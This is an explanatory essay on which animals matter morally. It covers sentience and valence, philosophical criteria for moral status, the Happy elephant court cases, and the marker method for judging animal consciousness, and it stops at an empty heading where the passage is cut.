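# Which animals matter morally, and how much: sentience, cognitive complexity and the risk of anthropomorphism

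## What is being judged: experience, moral status and moral weight

Which animals matter morally is partly a scientific question and partly an ethical one, and the two are easy to confuse. Scientists try to find out which species have experiences and what those experiences are like. Philosophers ask which kinds of experience, if any, give humans duties towards an animal, and how much its interests count compared with those of people and other animals.

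Cooks in British restaurants and homes commonly kill small crabs by dropping them live into boiling water. *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021), a survey of more than 300 studies for the UK government, describes research on how boiling affects crustaceans. In 1955, an experimenter saw edible crabs quickly shed their own limbs, move without coordination and try to escape. Later work found none of those movements in lobsters, but their nervous systems stayed intensely active for up to two and a half minutes.

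Anyone who winces at this has answered several questions without noticing. Does the crab detect the damage? Does it feel anything? If so, does the feeling hurt, or is it unpleasant in some other way? Does that matter morally, for the crab's own sake? How much does it matter compared with the cook's interests?

Detection is the easiest of these to study. Kasiouras, Hubbard and colleagues (2024), in *Putative Nociceptive Responses in a Decapod Crustacean*, put electrodes into the nerve centres of 20 shore crabs and recorded activity when they applied acetic acid or fine hairs to soft tissue. Such recordings can be evidence of nociception, the nervous system's detection of harmful stimuli, which can occur without felt pain. As Birch and colleagues point out, a person who touches a hot stove starts to pull the hand away before feeling pain. A crab could also recoil without feeling pain.

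### Having an experience

Whether the crab feels anything is a question about phenomenal consciousness. An animal is phenomenally conscious if it has any experiences at all, so that there is "something it is like" to be that animal, a phrase from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay on bats. "Conscious" also has weaker everyday meanings, such as being awake or responsive to one's surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* treats it as fairly uncontroversial that many animals are conscious in these weaker senses, since very many kinds sleep, wake, perceive and respond.

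In 1995 another philosopher, Ned Block, distinguished phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning and the rational control of action. Brain damage shows roughly how one might occur without the other. In *Phenomenal consciousness*, Humphrey (2025) recalls the rhesus monkey Helen, who seemed completely blind after a surgeon removed her primary visual cortex. Humphrey sat and played with her, offering treats for any attempt to use her eyes. Seven years later she was running around a complex arena, avoiding obstacles and picking peanuts off the floor.

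Helen could not say what this was like, but a human patient, DB, could. After surgery on one side of his visual cortex, he insisted that he saw nothing in the opposite half of his field of view. Yet when the psychologist Larry Weiskrantz made him guess the location and shape of objects there, he guessed correctly. Weiskrantz named the condition blindsight. It is an imperfect example of access without experience, because DB had to guess under pressure and did not reason freely from the visual information. Still, it means we cannot assume that an animal experiences information just because it uses it.

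Humphrey goes much further and takes blindsight as a model for the minds of most animal species, which he thinks process information but feel nothing. That is a big step, because Helen and DB had lost a piece of cortex that their vision normally depended on, and we can infer little from their condition about an intact brain that never had such a piece. Even if access and experience are distinct, as Block argues, access can still be evidence of experience, just as a fever is evidence of influenza in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's comparison.

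Self-consciousness is a separate capacity, a subject's awareness of itself as a being that persists through time. Simpler related abilities, such as keeping track of which sensations one's own movements have caused, are probably widespread among animals, but seeing oneself as a character in a life story may be uniquely human. A crab in a cooking pot could be in pain without seeing itself that way, or even knowing that it was in the sea yesterday.

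### Feeling good or bad

Valence is how good or bad an experience feels. Human pain has a sensory side, which registers an injury, and an affective side, which makes it unpleasant. People take morphine to relieve the unpleasantness. Looking at a grey wall is also an experience, but for most people it has little or no valence.

Sentience, in the sense that matters most for animal welfare, is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Many writers use the word more broadly, for the capacity to have any experience at all. Browning and Birch (2022), in *Animal sentience*, set out both uses. Humphrey prefers the broad one. *Neurobiological emergentism* (2025) does too, arguing that sentience means feeling and should therefore include all felt experience. The UK's Animal Welfare Committee has defined sentience more narrowly, as the capacity for pain, distress or harm, which leaves out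 pleasure.

The ambiguity causes errors when people cite authorities. In 2012 a group of scientists stated in the Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness that all mammals and birds, and many other animals including octopuses, have nervous systems complex enough to support conscious experience. Browning and Birch read this as a statement about sentience in the broad sense. Someone who cites the declaration as proof that octopuses suffer is claiming more than the scientists did.

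Shepherd (2024), in *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies*, imagines "Vulcans", who are phenomenally conscious but whose experiences lack valence, so nothing ever feels good or bad to them. Vulcans are therefore not sentient in the narrower sense. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Boundaries of Consideration*, distinguishes two positions that differ on whether it would be wrong to treat a Vulcan as a mere object. Under narrow sentientism, a creature has interests that count morally if and only if it can feel pleasure and pain. Under broad sentientism, any felt experience is enough. Shepherd thinks the Vulcan case gives us reason to favour the broad view.

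### Mattering, and how much

An animal has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can have duties to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* puts the same idea in terms of who can be wronged. A thief who takes a crab from a fisherman's pot wrongs the fisherman. A cook who boils that crab alive may wrong the crab, but only if it has moral status. The crab does not need to understand moral claims to have that status, since babies cannot recognise them either and we can still wrong a baby.

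Sentience is a fact about an animal's mind, and it takes an argument to show that a sentient animal has moral status. The usual argument is that a being that can feel bad has an interest in not feeling bad, and that it is wrong to ignore that interest. This does not settle how much a crab's interests matter compared with anyone else's. UK law has recognised crabs as sentient since 2022, but what this means for how kitchens may treat them was still unsettled in July 2026. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026) reports that the Animal Law Foundation was then advising the Welsh Government on how people may kill them.

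Moral weight is how much an individual's interests count compared with those of others. Two people may agree that a crab and a dog both have moral status but disagree about whether a minute of the crab's pain counts for as much as a minute of the dog's. This disagreement matters a great deal because so many animals are involved. Browning and Birch cite an estimate that people farm at least 250 billion decapods (the order of crustaceans that includes crabs, lobsters and prawns) a year, and they think the wild catch is probably much bigger. If, for illustration, one decapod's interests counted for a thousandth of a human's, the animals farmed in a single year would carry the weight of 250 million people. If they counted for a millionth, the total would be 250,000 people.

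### Which animals, and what is it like for them?

In 2000, the philosopher Colin Allen separated two questions about animal consciousness. The distribution question is which animals besides humans are conscious, and the phenomenological question is what their experiences are like. Nagel assumed that bats have experiences but doubted that humans could ever know what it is like to navigate by echo. Whether crabs have experiences at all is still an open question.

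People can be right that an animal has experiences, as monkeys surely do, but wrong about what those experiences are. Veit (2025), in *Animal consciousness*, takes an example from the philosopher Heather Browning: zoo visitors see monkeys in a cage and mistakenly think that the animals feel imprisoned, though the cage may give them far more three-dimensional space to roam than an open island would.

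Some philosophers hold that science cannot study experience because experience is private. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that privacy alone threatens only answers to the phenomenological question (what animals' experiences are like). Ruling out an answer to the distribution question (which animals are conscious) requires the further assumption that consciousness explains no behaviour except speech. If experience helps to cause other behaviour, that behaviour can be evidence of experience.

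Both questions raise the problem of other minds, which is how anyone can know that another being has experiences. For other people, the answer is probably an inference to the best explanation. People describe their experiences in great detail, and what they say mostly fits their facial expressions and actions. The hypothesis that they feel much as the listener does explains this far better than the hypothesis that they are all unfeeling automatons who share an elaborate delusion. Philosophers may still doubt that other people have minds, but nobody would base a policy on that doubt.

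Scientists have reason to be unsure whether bees have experiences. Bees cannot tell us, and attempts to teach animals human-like language have mostly involved great apes, with some work on parrots and dolphins. None of these animals has learned to converse well enough to settle whether it has experiences. Similarity to human brains, which is useful evidence for some other animals, is little help with bees. Birch and colleagues describe how this similarity decreases across animal groups. Other mammals share with humans a six-layered neocortex, the outer sheet of the brain most closely linked to experience in people. Birds have a structure with similar connections but a different arrangement, while fish have nothing that closely resembles it. Invertebrates are separated from humans by more than 500 million years of evolution, and their brains lack even the basic vertebrate division into forebrain,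 midbrain and hindbrain.

An animal whose brain is very different from ours may still have a mind, just as octopuses can see with eyes organised very differently from those of mammals. But bees can't tell us what they experience and their anatomy is hard to interpret, so the case for bee sentience relies heavily on behaviour, which blindsight and the hot stove example give us reason to distrust as evidence of experience. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux raises this concern even about mammals, arguing that a "defensive survival circuit" distinct from the mechanisms of conscious fear controls much of what looks like fear.

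### How animal minds left science and came back

In the seventeenth century, René Descartes portrayed animals as machines that run on reflexes. His view was more complicated than his reputation suggests, since he granted that animals have sensations, and it is unclear how his categories relate to the modern concept of phenomenal consciousness. Charles Darwin argued for mental continuity between humans and other species, above all in *The Descent of Man* (1871). His evidence included experiments on how earthworms handle leaves, but he relied heavily on anecdotes from correspondents, which his protégé George Romanes continued to collect.

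Some Darwinians doubted that such stories could show anything about experience. T. H. Huxley reported in 1874 that a frog still makes much the same reflex movements after losing large parts of its brain, and concluded that consciousness has no effect on behaviour. If so, no behaviour could count as evidence of consciousness. The psychologist William James replied in 1890 that pleasures and pains match biological needs suspiciously well. Burning hurts, for example, while breathing does not, and natural selection could have produced this match only if feelings affected behaviour. The reply still has force, and most attempts to infer mental states from behaviour depend on some version of it.

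Because he distrusted anecdotes, Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1894 the rule now known as Morgan's canon, which forbids explaining behaviour by a higher mental faculty where a lower one will do. The American behaviourists John B. Watson, from 1913, and later B. F. Skinner went further and rejected all explanations in terms of unobservable mental states. But behaviourists struggled to exclude mental states from the start. Edward Thorndike's experiments on animals escaping from puzzle boxes had helped to launch behaviourism, yet his law of learning referred to the animal's "satisfaction or discomfort", and Edward Tolman watched rats pause in mazes as if they were trying out the routes in their heads. European ethologists, who studied animals in the field as well as in captivity, also mostly avoided the subject of consciousness.

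Donald Griffin ended scientists' silence about animal consciousness in the 1970s. He called his programme cognitive ethology and treated flexible behaviour as the chief sign of consciousness. Critics attacked the programme heavily, but Griffin was already known for proving that bats use echolocation, so he was hard to dismiss as a sentimentalist.

The field has grown quickly since about 2010, for two reasons. The science of human consciousness had come to rely on experiments with macaques, which make little sense unless macaques are conscious, and researchers began to look at other species. Meanwhile, people who wanted better legal protection for animals needed evidence. These two motives conflict over how animals should be studied. Stevan Harnad, the editor of the journal *Animal Sentience*, founded in 2016, refuses to publish studies that harm their subjects, while many of the techniques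 that most excite neuroscientists are invasive. The field is also small. The philosopher Jonathan Birch co-wrote the encyclopedia's entry on animal consciousness, the UK review and the article with Browning, so agreement among the three is weaker support than it looks. Veit declares the age of behaviourist denial "finally over", which seems a fair description of the profession, although some sceptics remain, as Humphrey's article of the same year shows.

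Many traditions outside the modern West take animal sentience for granted. Hindu, Buddhist and Jain traditions regard animals as fellow sentient beings, often because a person might be reborn as an animal. Many indigenous peoples of the Americas hold that animals see themselves as people and their burrows as houses, although some cultures attribute sentience to whole species and not to the individual animal. Widespread belief in animal sentience does not establish that it exists, and these traditions disagree about which living things are sentient. Buddhists have generally denied sentience to plants, while Jains attribute a form of it to them. But the history of these traditions suggests that treating animals as unfeeling until proven otherwise was a habit of the modern West, and that it needs a defence like any other starting assumption.

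### The order of the work

The questions about the crab depend on one another, so it helps to take them in order. The first is what makes an animal matter morally, because the answer determines which capacities to look for. If only pleasure and pain count, proof that a crab has visual experience would not be enough to show that it matters. The second is which observations would make the relevant capacity more probable. Researchers then need to set safeguards against misleading human analogies before they run the tests and interpret the results, because it is too easy to read a familiar feeling into a result afterwards.

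A judgement usually has to cover a whole group of species. There are about 15,000 species of decapod, and people drafting laws or welfare codes cannot wait for evidence on each one, since nobody has studied most of them for sentience. Comparing the moral weight of different animals comes last, because an animal's weight depends on what it can feel and on how likely it is to feel anything.

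## Choosing what makes an animal matter morally

Most philosophers who think that animals matter morally begin with suffering. Their argument has three premises:

1. A being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering.
2. Like interests deserve like consideration, whoever has them.
3. Many animals can suffer.

If all three are true, the suffering of those animals counts morally, and it counts for as much as equal suffering in a human.

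The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham put the idea in its best-known form in the 1780s, when he asked of animals, "Can they suffer?" He noted that the French had already stopped treating black skin as a reason to leave a person at a tormentor's mercy, and he hoped people would one day see that the number of legs, a hairy skin or a tail was no better a reason. He also rejected the ability to reason or speak as the boundary, arguing that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby.

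The philosopher Peter Singer revived the argument in the 1970s. He popularised "speciesism", a term Richard Ryder had coined for prejudice in favour of one's own species. Singer wrote that speciesists give more weight to the interests of their own species when interests clash, just as racists do for their own race.

### Testing the premises

Someone could reject the first premise by arguing that having interests requires more than feeling. Faria (2022), in *Moral Considerability*, tests this objection against the three standard theories of well-being. According to hedonism, only pleasure makes a life go better and only pain makes it go worse, so any animal in pain is badly off.

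On the desire theory, a life goes well when the individual gets what it wants. If wanting things takes a more sophisticated mind than most animals have, as a sceptic might say, then babies have no desires either, and the theory implies that an anaesthetic during an operation does a baby no good. Faria offers desire theorists two ways to avoid this result. They can count the desires an individual would have if it were well informed and reflected rationally, or hold that anything in pain wants the pain to stop. The second is much more convincing, because it is hard to say what a crab would want after rational reflection, or whether a creature capable of it would still be a crab.

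The third theory is that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for us whether or not we want or enjoy them. Perhaps animals cannot have most of these goods. But even on this theory, suffering is bad for people because of how it feels, and being more intelligent would not make a burn hurt more. So suffering should also be bad for an animal that feels the same thing.

The first premise therefore looks safe. But the three premises leave out a step, from "this is bad for the crab" to "this gives me a duty to the crab". Faria assumes that step without arguing for it. Many of the rival views below accept that animals have interests but deny that those interests create duties.

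The second premise is the principle of equal consideration, that equal interests count equally. Two individuals have equal interests in not suffering if their suffering would be equally intense and last equally long. Faria defends the principle as the default, arguing that if everyone's interests matter and nobody has given a good reason to rank them, they matter equally. Opponents must then offer a reason for ranking, but the principle is only as well supported as the replies to the reasons they offer.

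Equal consideration does not require equal treatment. A punch that barely hurts an adult human could badly hurt a piglet, so the piglet needs more protection from punches. Nor does the principle imply that animals suffer as much as people do. It applies only to equal interests, so it would hold even if human pain were always worse. Some people think human pain is worse because humans understand and dread it, but understanding can also make pain easier to bear. A patient who knows that a painful treatment will save her life has a comfort that a dog at the vet's does not. Faria quotes the philosopher Bernard Rollin, who argued that if animals really live only in the present, an animal in pain cannot even hope for the pain to end.

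Valadez, in *Problems with Sentientist Politics*, makes a different objection to the principle. He is responding to the political theorist Alasdair Cochrane, who holds that all sentient animals have equal moral worth. Cochrane refuses to base moral status on moral agency, partly because people have that capacity to different degrees. Valadez replies that sentience varies too. A chimpanzee that can recall particular events from its past may carry the trauma of early abuse for life, while a frog probably cannot. If variation rules out agency as a basis for equal status, it should rule out sentience as well.

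Cochrane could answer that sentience is a threshold, and that everyone above it counts equally. But people who favour agency can say the same about agency, so Valadez is right that variation alone gives no reason to prefer one to the other. His case against equal consideration is weaker. If an ape suffers more in a cage than a frog does, the ape has a stronger interest in staying out of one, and equal consideration already gives more weight to stronger interests. Valadez bases his levels of moral status on vulnerability and need, not on some animals being worth more than others, so his view is closer to Cochrane's than he suggests.

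None of this shows that killing an animal painlessly is wrong. Bentham thought it was fine to eat animals because they do not spend their lives anticipating death. "We are the better for it, and they are never the worse," he wrote. Singer has held that only rational, self-aware beings with a connection to their own future have a morally significant interest in continuing to live.

An essay in the journal The Philosopher uses imaginary people to argue against this view. Mary is a brilliant mathematician. Fred has late-stage dementia and never thinks beyond the next second, but he enjoys every second he has. Mary has the better claim to a job teaching mathematics, but the essayist holds that killing Fred for his organs would wrong him just as killing Mary would wrong her. Sara also has dementia, but she can remember one minute back and plan one minute ahead. Anyone who thinks that Sara has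 an interest in living and Fred does not must say how many seconds of foresight such an interest requires. The essayist thinks any answer would be arbitrary, and concludes that being conscious is enough.

Fred's case is persuasive, but the argument about seconds is not, because some men are bald even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. A simpler explanation of Fred's case is that death would take away time he would enjoy. That is a loss to him whether or not he can foresee it, and it would be a loss to a contented hen too.

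The third premise is empirical. Faria considers vertebrates and octopuses sentient and the question still open for other invertebrates. The premise is only about "many animals", so it would still hold even if some of these judgements were wrong.

### The case for reason

Immanuel Kant divided the world into persons, who are rational and have a value that nobody may trade away, and things, which people may use as they like. He classed animals as things but still objected to cruelty towards them. He told his students that someone who shoots a dog because it is too old to work breaks no duty to the dog but damages their own humanity, since people who are cruel to animals become hard towards other people.

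Only a being that can ask whether its desires are good reasons to act can have duties. If morality consists of demands that such beings make on one another, it seems natural that it should protect those beings. Taken strictly, this criterion would include rational adults and any rational aliens but exclude almost every known animal, along with babies and people in comas.

Kant's account of cruelty is mistaken about who is wronged. If psychologists found that torturing cats made people gentler with children, Kant's objection to torturing cats would disappear. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, someone who sets a cat on fire or whips a severely brain-damaged child wrongs the victim, and does not merely show disrespect for humanity.

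The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard keeps much of Kant's theory but rejects his conclusion about animals. She agrees that humans, apparently unlike other animals, have to decide whether a desire gives them a reason to act. But she argues that when we demand respect from others, we want them to treat our natural concerns as important. Many of these concerns, such as avoiding pain, come from our animal nature, not our rationality. Someone who demands relief from pain because pain is bad therefore has no good reason to ignore the same pain in a dog.

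A critic could reply that the demand is part of a bargain in which I respect your pain because you can respect mine, and that a dog cannot take part. That position would be consistent, but it would also exclude babies, and few people believe that their own pain matters only because they can respect the pain of others. Korsgaard distinguishes between those who can have duties and those to whom duties are owed. This distinction seems right, and it means that a Kantian can accept sentience as a ground of moral status.

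### Lives, selves and choices

The American philosopher Tom Regan thought that being able to feel pain was not enough to ground rights. He based rights on being the "subject of a life", an individual with desires, preferences, beliefs, feelings, memories and expectations, and with a welfare that matters to it whatever anyone else thinks. His clearest examples were normal mammals at least a year old. A crab that feels pain but has no memories or expectations would not qualify, though Regan left open whether an animal could have rights on some other basis.

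Regan also had a different view from Singer of what we owe to animals that meet his criterion. Singer, a utilitarian, thinks harming one animal can be right if it satisfies more interests than it frustrates. Regan thought that using an animal merely as a means violates its rights, however much others benefit. Other philosophers also resist such trade-offs but extend rights to all sentient animals, so one can reject the trade-offs without accepting Regan's stricter criterion.

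Self-awareness is a popular alternative, but which animals have it depends on what the word means. Valadez uses the philosopher David DeGrazia's division of self-awareness into three kinds. Bodily self-awareness is the ability to tell one's own body from its surroundings. Probably all sentient animals have it, since otherwise they might eat their own limbs. Social self-awareness is knowing one's place in a group. Apes and dolphins have a lot of it, while chuckwalla lizards, which rarely interact except to mate, have little. Introspective self-awareness is awareness of one's own thoughts and desires. It may be much rarer, although there is some evidence of it in rats and honeybees.

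If moral status requires only bodily self-awareness, about as many animals qualify as under a sentience criterion. Requiring introspection would exclude many animals that can suffer, and it is hard to see why they should be excluded. A man screaming with a kidney stone is probably not reflecting on his mental states, but his pain still matters. Self-awareness may greatly affect how bad captivity or death is for an animal, and some philosophers think richer cognition raises moral weight, but an animal does not seem to need self-awareness to matter morally.

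Agency, the capacity to act and not merely react, is a more interesting rival criterion. The philosopher Jeff Sebo distinguishes two kinds of action. The first is acting on a judgement about what one has reason to do. The second is acting because something in the world seems to call for a response, as when a hare sees a fox and runs. People often act in the second way, and Sebo thinks it is widespread among animals. He argues that every being capable of this second kind of action has a right to life, liberty and property.

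The best reason to care about agency is that a concern with suffering alone could permit people to engineer farm animals that cannot feel pain, or to keep animals captive as long as they do not suffer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers have proposed the first, and Cochrane has argued that the second is permissible. Michaël Lessard (2024) prefers to base animals' legal protection on agency because it would give them a claim to decide how their own lives go.

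Marc Wilcox argues that all agents are sentient and all sentient beings are agents. If so, sentience and agency include the same animals as grounds for moral concern, and agency only adds a duty to let them make choices. The two grounds conflict only if some agents feel nothing. A swarm of honeybees, for example, compares possible nest sites and chooses one. Each bee may matter morally, but few people would say that someone could also wrong the swarm itself. An agent without feelings can be thwarted, but apparently it would not mind. This suggests that freedom to choose is part of what is good for a sentient animal, rather than a separate reason the animal matters morally.

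### Species and relationships

Perhaps humans matter simply because they are human. This view has the advantages of protecting every baby and every person with dementia without testing anyone's abilities, and of matching how most legal systems work. It would exclude every nonhuman, however intelligent or sensitive.

Singer and others object that species is a biological category, and that being born into one is luck, like being born in Malaysia or Canada. Defenders of favoring humans can reply that loyalty to one's own kind is more like loyalty to family than like racism, since parents may save their own child before a stranger's without being bigots. But these parents don't think the stranger's child can be treated as an object. Loyalty might justify putting humans first in an emergency, but it doesn't explain why animals wouldn't matter at all.

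Relationships have the same limitation, in that they are better at explaining why we owe more to some animals than why we owe anything to any of them. In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka give basic rights to every sentient animal, then argue for further rights that depend on the animal's relationship to people. Domestic animals should count as citizens, because people bred them to depend on human society. Wild animals should have sovereignty over their territories, and animals such as squirrels and raccoons, which live among people without being domesticated, should have a secure right of residence. If relationships were the only ground of moral status, a pet rabbit would matter but a wild rabbit would not, and a hermit with no family or friends might not either.

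### The argument from species overlap

Bentham's comparison of the horse and the baby already contained an objection to the view that some mental ability makes all humans, and no animals, matter morally. Some humans lack demanding abilities, such as reasoning about moral rules, and any ability modest enough for every human to have is also found in some animals. Philosophers have long called this the argument from marginal cases, but "species overlap" describes the logic better and avoids calling people with severe cognitive disabilities marginal.

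The argument shows that people cannot consistently believe that all humans have full moral status, that no animal does, and that a mental ability makes the difference. This does not prove that animals matter, because someone could restore consistency by giving up the first belief and denying that babies matter. Hardly anyone is willing to do that, so people who want to keep the moral boundary between humans and animals must base it on something other than an individual's present abilities.

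On one view, an individual's moral status depends on the capacities normal for its kind. Humans are normally rational, so a person who will never be rational would still have the status of a rational being. But it is odd for one individual's status to depend on what others can do. Suppose surgeons gave a single dog the mind of an intelligent adult human, able to plan, argue and beg them not to operate again. On this view, the dog would have no more claim on them than before, because dogs normally lack such minds, but most of us would think that the change in the dog itself mattered.

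A defender could let individuals qualify by either their own abilities or their kind's. That would protect both the clever dog and the baby, but the defender would also need a separate reason why belonging to a rational kind matters, which is the question the appeal to kinds was meant to answer.

Another candidate is potential, since a baby will normally grow up to reason and a piglet will not. This distinguishes healthy babies from piglets, but it doesn't cover a child who has a fatal brain condition or a person in the last stage of dementia. Having the potential for a status is also different from having it, just as a medical student is a potential surgeon but should not yet be allowed to operate. Sandin, a Swedish philosopher, claims that whatever trait one picks, some animal will have more of it than some human has or could develop.

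The Kantian philosopher Allen Wood uses a broader criterion, which includes any being that has rationality potentially, had it once, has part of it, or has the conditions necessary for it. This covers nearly all humans, including those with dementia. But many animals have components of rationality, such as perception, desire and memory, so a criterion broad enough to protect every human includes those animals too. Wood's criterion therefore fails to justify drawing the moral boundary around humans, but it provides a fairly good Kantian argument for including animals.

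Being somebody's child does not fully explain why a human baby matters morally, because an orphan whom nobody loves can still be wronged. Many dogs also have closer relationships with humans than some people do. And if a baby mattered because of its relationships, cruelty to it would mainly be a wrong against its parents.

These answers are strong enough that no mental ability seems to include all humans and exclude all other animals. The argument is weaker against relying on species membership alone, which never depended on abilities, and it cannot show how much an animal's interests count. But it does make sentience a more attractive criterion, because babies, people with dementia and dogs all qualify for the same reason. Sentience may still exclude a few humans, such as those who have permanently lost all consciousness. If we have duties to them, those duties need another basis, perhaps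 their past wishes or their families.

### Does anything have to feel good or bad?

Everyone in the debate so far can agree that an animal in pain has something at stake. In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers asks whether the same is true of Vulcans, imaginary beings who are conscious but have no valence. The name comes from *Star Trek*, but his Vulcans are more extreme than Mr Spock. Chalmers thinks it would be plainly wrong to kill a Vulcan for a trivial gain, such as a quicker journey to work. He concludes that consciousness matters morally even without valence.

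The Vulcan example is powerful, but a Vulcan has much more than consciousness. It reasons, so Kant would have called it a person. It may also have projects, such as finishing a proof or exploring a planet, and death would end them. Our reluctance to kill it could come from any of these.

We can test whether the original Vulcan's desires and plans matter by imagining a creature without them, whose entire mental life is the sight of a grey wall it has no feelings about. It is much harder to feel that ending this creature's experience would be bad for it. Frustrating the plans of a philosophical zombie, a being with projects but no experience at all, does not seem to wrong it either, at least if we are certain that it has no experience. So the original Vulcan may matter because it consciously wants things, which is more than bare experience and less than pleasure or pain.

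A defender of valence can also doubt that the Vulcan case makes sense. If a Vulcan cares about finishing its proof, perhaps failure must feel at least slightly bad, in which case the Vulcan has valence. Otherwise, it is unclear in what sense the Vulcan cares. People sometimes pursue goals out of duty without expecting pleasure, so conscious desire without valence may be possible, but nobody has shown that a whole mind could work that way.

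The case therefore leaves it uncertain whether valence is necessary for moral status, but gives no reason to doubt that it is sufficient. For real animals, the disagreement matters only when evidence suggests that an animal has experiences but doesn't show whether any of them feels good or bad. For instance, researchers might show that an insect consciously sees but be unable to tell whether anything hurts it. They would need more evidence to conclude that the insect matters on the narrow view, but might already have enough on Chalmers's view.

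### The elephant who went to court

In 2018 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American organisation that seeks legal rights for animals, asked a New York court to free an Asian elephant called Happy. It used habeas corpus, an old procedure that lets a court examine whether someone's detention is lawful and order their release. Happy had been captured at about the age of one and had lived at the Bronx Zoo since 1977. In 2002 two other elephants attacked her companion Grumpy, and the zoo put Grumpy down. In 2006 the zoo put down a later companion who had fallen ill. After that, Happy lived apart from other elephants, though next to one she did not get on with.

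The organisation argued that Happy had a right to liberty because she was autonomous and had an exceptionally complex mind, and it asked for her transfer to a sanctuary. It did not accuse the zoo of cruelty or of breaking any welfare law. Elephant researchers gave sworn statements about elephants' memory, empathy, self-awareness and responses to death. One of them, Joyce Poole, defined autonomy as behaviour that an animal directs by an internal cognitive process and not by reflex alone. The statements described elephants in general, and none of these researchers assessed Happy's situation. The zoo's staff replied that Happy was healthy, knew her keepers and had become distressed during short moves within the zoo.

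The trial judge called Happy an intelligent, autonomous being who might be entitled to liberty, but dismissed the case because earlier rulings limited habeas corpus to humans. In June 2022 New York's highest court upheld the dismissal by five votes to two. DiFiore (2022), in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, wrote for the majority that habeas corpus protects the liberty of humans "because they are humans", and that an animal's intelligence or autonomy does not determine whether it applies. The majority accepted that animals are "unquestionably" sentient, but thought the legislature should decide what further protection sentience deserves.

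The majority also argued that rights usually go with duties. They wrote that animals can take on legal duties "neither individually nor collectively", whereas the human species can. This argument appeals to the normal capacities of a species, and it has the same weakness in court as in philosophy. Judge Wilson, dissenting, pointed out that children and profoundly disabled adults have rights without duties, and that Americans have a legal duty not to capture bald eagles even though eagles have no duties to them.

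Wilson would have sent the case back for a full hearing. He noted that English and American judges had used habeas corpus to free enslaved people whom the law treated as property. He warned against equating their suffering with that of animals. The majority called the comparison "odious". Wilson asked whether confinement could be so cruel, and so contrary to an elephant's nature, that a court should be able to examine it. He would have weighed Happy's interest in leaving against the zoo's interest in keeping her, which he thought slight because the zoo had already decided to end its elephant programme.

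Judge Rivera went further and would have ordered the transfer. She held that confinement harms an autonomous animal by taking away its freedom, however well its keepers look after it. She also accused the majority of circular reasoning for saying that humans have a right to liberty because they are humans with liberty rights. Her criticism is fair if the majority's reasoning is taken as moral philosophy, but that reasoning is easier to defend as a reading of a legal procedure that no court in the country had ever extended to an animal.

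The majority's best point was that if autonomy is enough, the same claim could be made for dogs, pigs and chickens, many of which live in far tighter confinement than Happy did. Both dissenters tried to set domestic animals apart because people have bred them to live with humans, but an animal bred for captivity is not necessarily content in a crate. Basing Happy's claim on her unusual mind made it easier to present her as an exception, but it offered little to a hen that suffers and would do badly in a test of self-awareness. The argument from sentience, in contrast, would cover so many animals that judges are likely to leave it to legislators.

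The ruling also did not establish what elephants feel or understand. Happy had once passed a mirror test, and Wilson inferred from her abilities that she knew she was alone. But he was deciding whether the case could go ahead, so he had to take her side's evidence as true. No judge heard witnesses argue over whether elephants grieve or understand death.

Happy died on 26 May 2026 without reaching a sanctuary, according to Born Free USA's *Tell the Bronx Zoo*, an appeal to move Patty, the zoo's last elephant. In January 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court had unanimously rejected a similar petition for five elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo, ruling that the state's habeas corpus law applies only to persons and that an elephant is not a person, however sophisticated its mind.

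By 2024 the same organisation had also taken the argument to Hawaii, on behalf of the elephants Mari and Vaigai. *Should Animals Have Human Rights?* (Heaton, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two have spent more than 30 years in an enclosure of about 1.5 acres at the Honolulu Zoo. The organisation again relied on experts in elephant cognition. Eugene Fahey, a former New York judge who had expressed doubts about excluding animals in an earlier chimpanzee case, filed a supporting brief. The Hawaii Supreme Court heard the arguments in November 2026 and had apparently not ruled by early December.

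## Choosing what counts as evidence of experience

If sentience makes an animal matter, we need to find out which animals are sentient. No instrument detects experience, so scientists look for markers, which are observable traits of behaviour, cognition or anatomy that raise the probability of consciousness without proving it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares markers with the signs people once used to recognise gold. Long before anyone knew about gold atoms, people picked out samples that were shiny and easy to shape, though some turned out to be something else. People agreed that gold was shiny, but consciousness researchers disagree about which traits to look for.

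### The marker method

Andrews, Birch and Sebo (2025), in *Evaluating animal consciousness*, recommend the marker method. Researchers first choose one kind of experience, such as seeing an object or feeling pain. They compare cases in which people have that experience with cases in which the nervous system responds without it, and look for behaviour that the experience best explains. Then they look for similar behaviour in an animal. If they find it, they check whether something other than experience would explain it just as well. If not, they raise their estimate of the probability that the animal is conscious.

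Scientific American's *The Secret to Understanding Animal Consciousness May Be Joy*, a 2025 interview with Jeff Sebo, mentions bees that roll a ball around for no apparent reward. People usually enjoy playing, and carry on partly because they enjoy it, so the bees' behaviour could be a marker of joy. But the bees might instead have been looking for food, or practising movements that they use on flowers. Experimenters can test the food explanation by giving the bees plenty to eat elsewhere. Practice is harder to exclude, because an animal may enjoy practising, as kittens seem to enjoy pouncing. Sebo argues that play has no obvious direct evolutionary advantage, but practising useful movements would be one.

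How strongly a marker counts as evidence also depends on who or what has it. Fluent language is excellent evidence of certain thoughts and feelings in people. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are fluent too, but York University's *Researchers outline new approach for better assessing animal consciousness* quotes the three philosophers' warning that language alone "is not strong evidence of consciousness in nonhuman systems". Companies train these programs on enormous amounts of human writing, so we would expect them to produce convincing sentences about pain whether or not they felt any. If a parrot that had never heard anyone talk about pain described being in pain, that would be much harder to explain unless it felt pain.

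### Behaviour and what produces it

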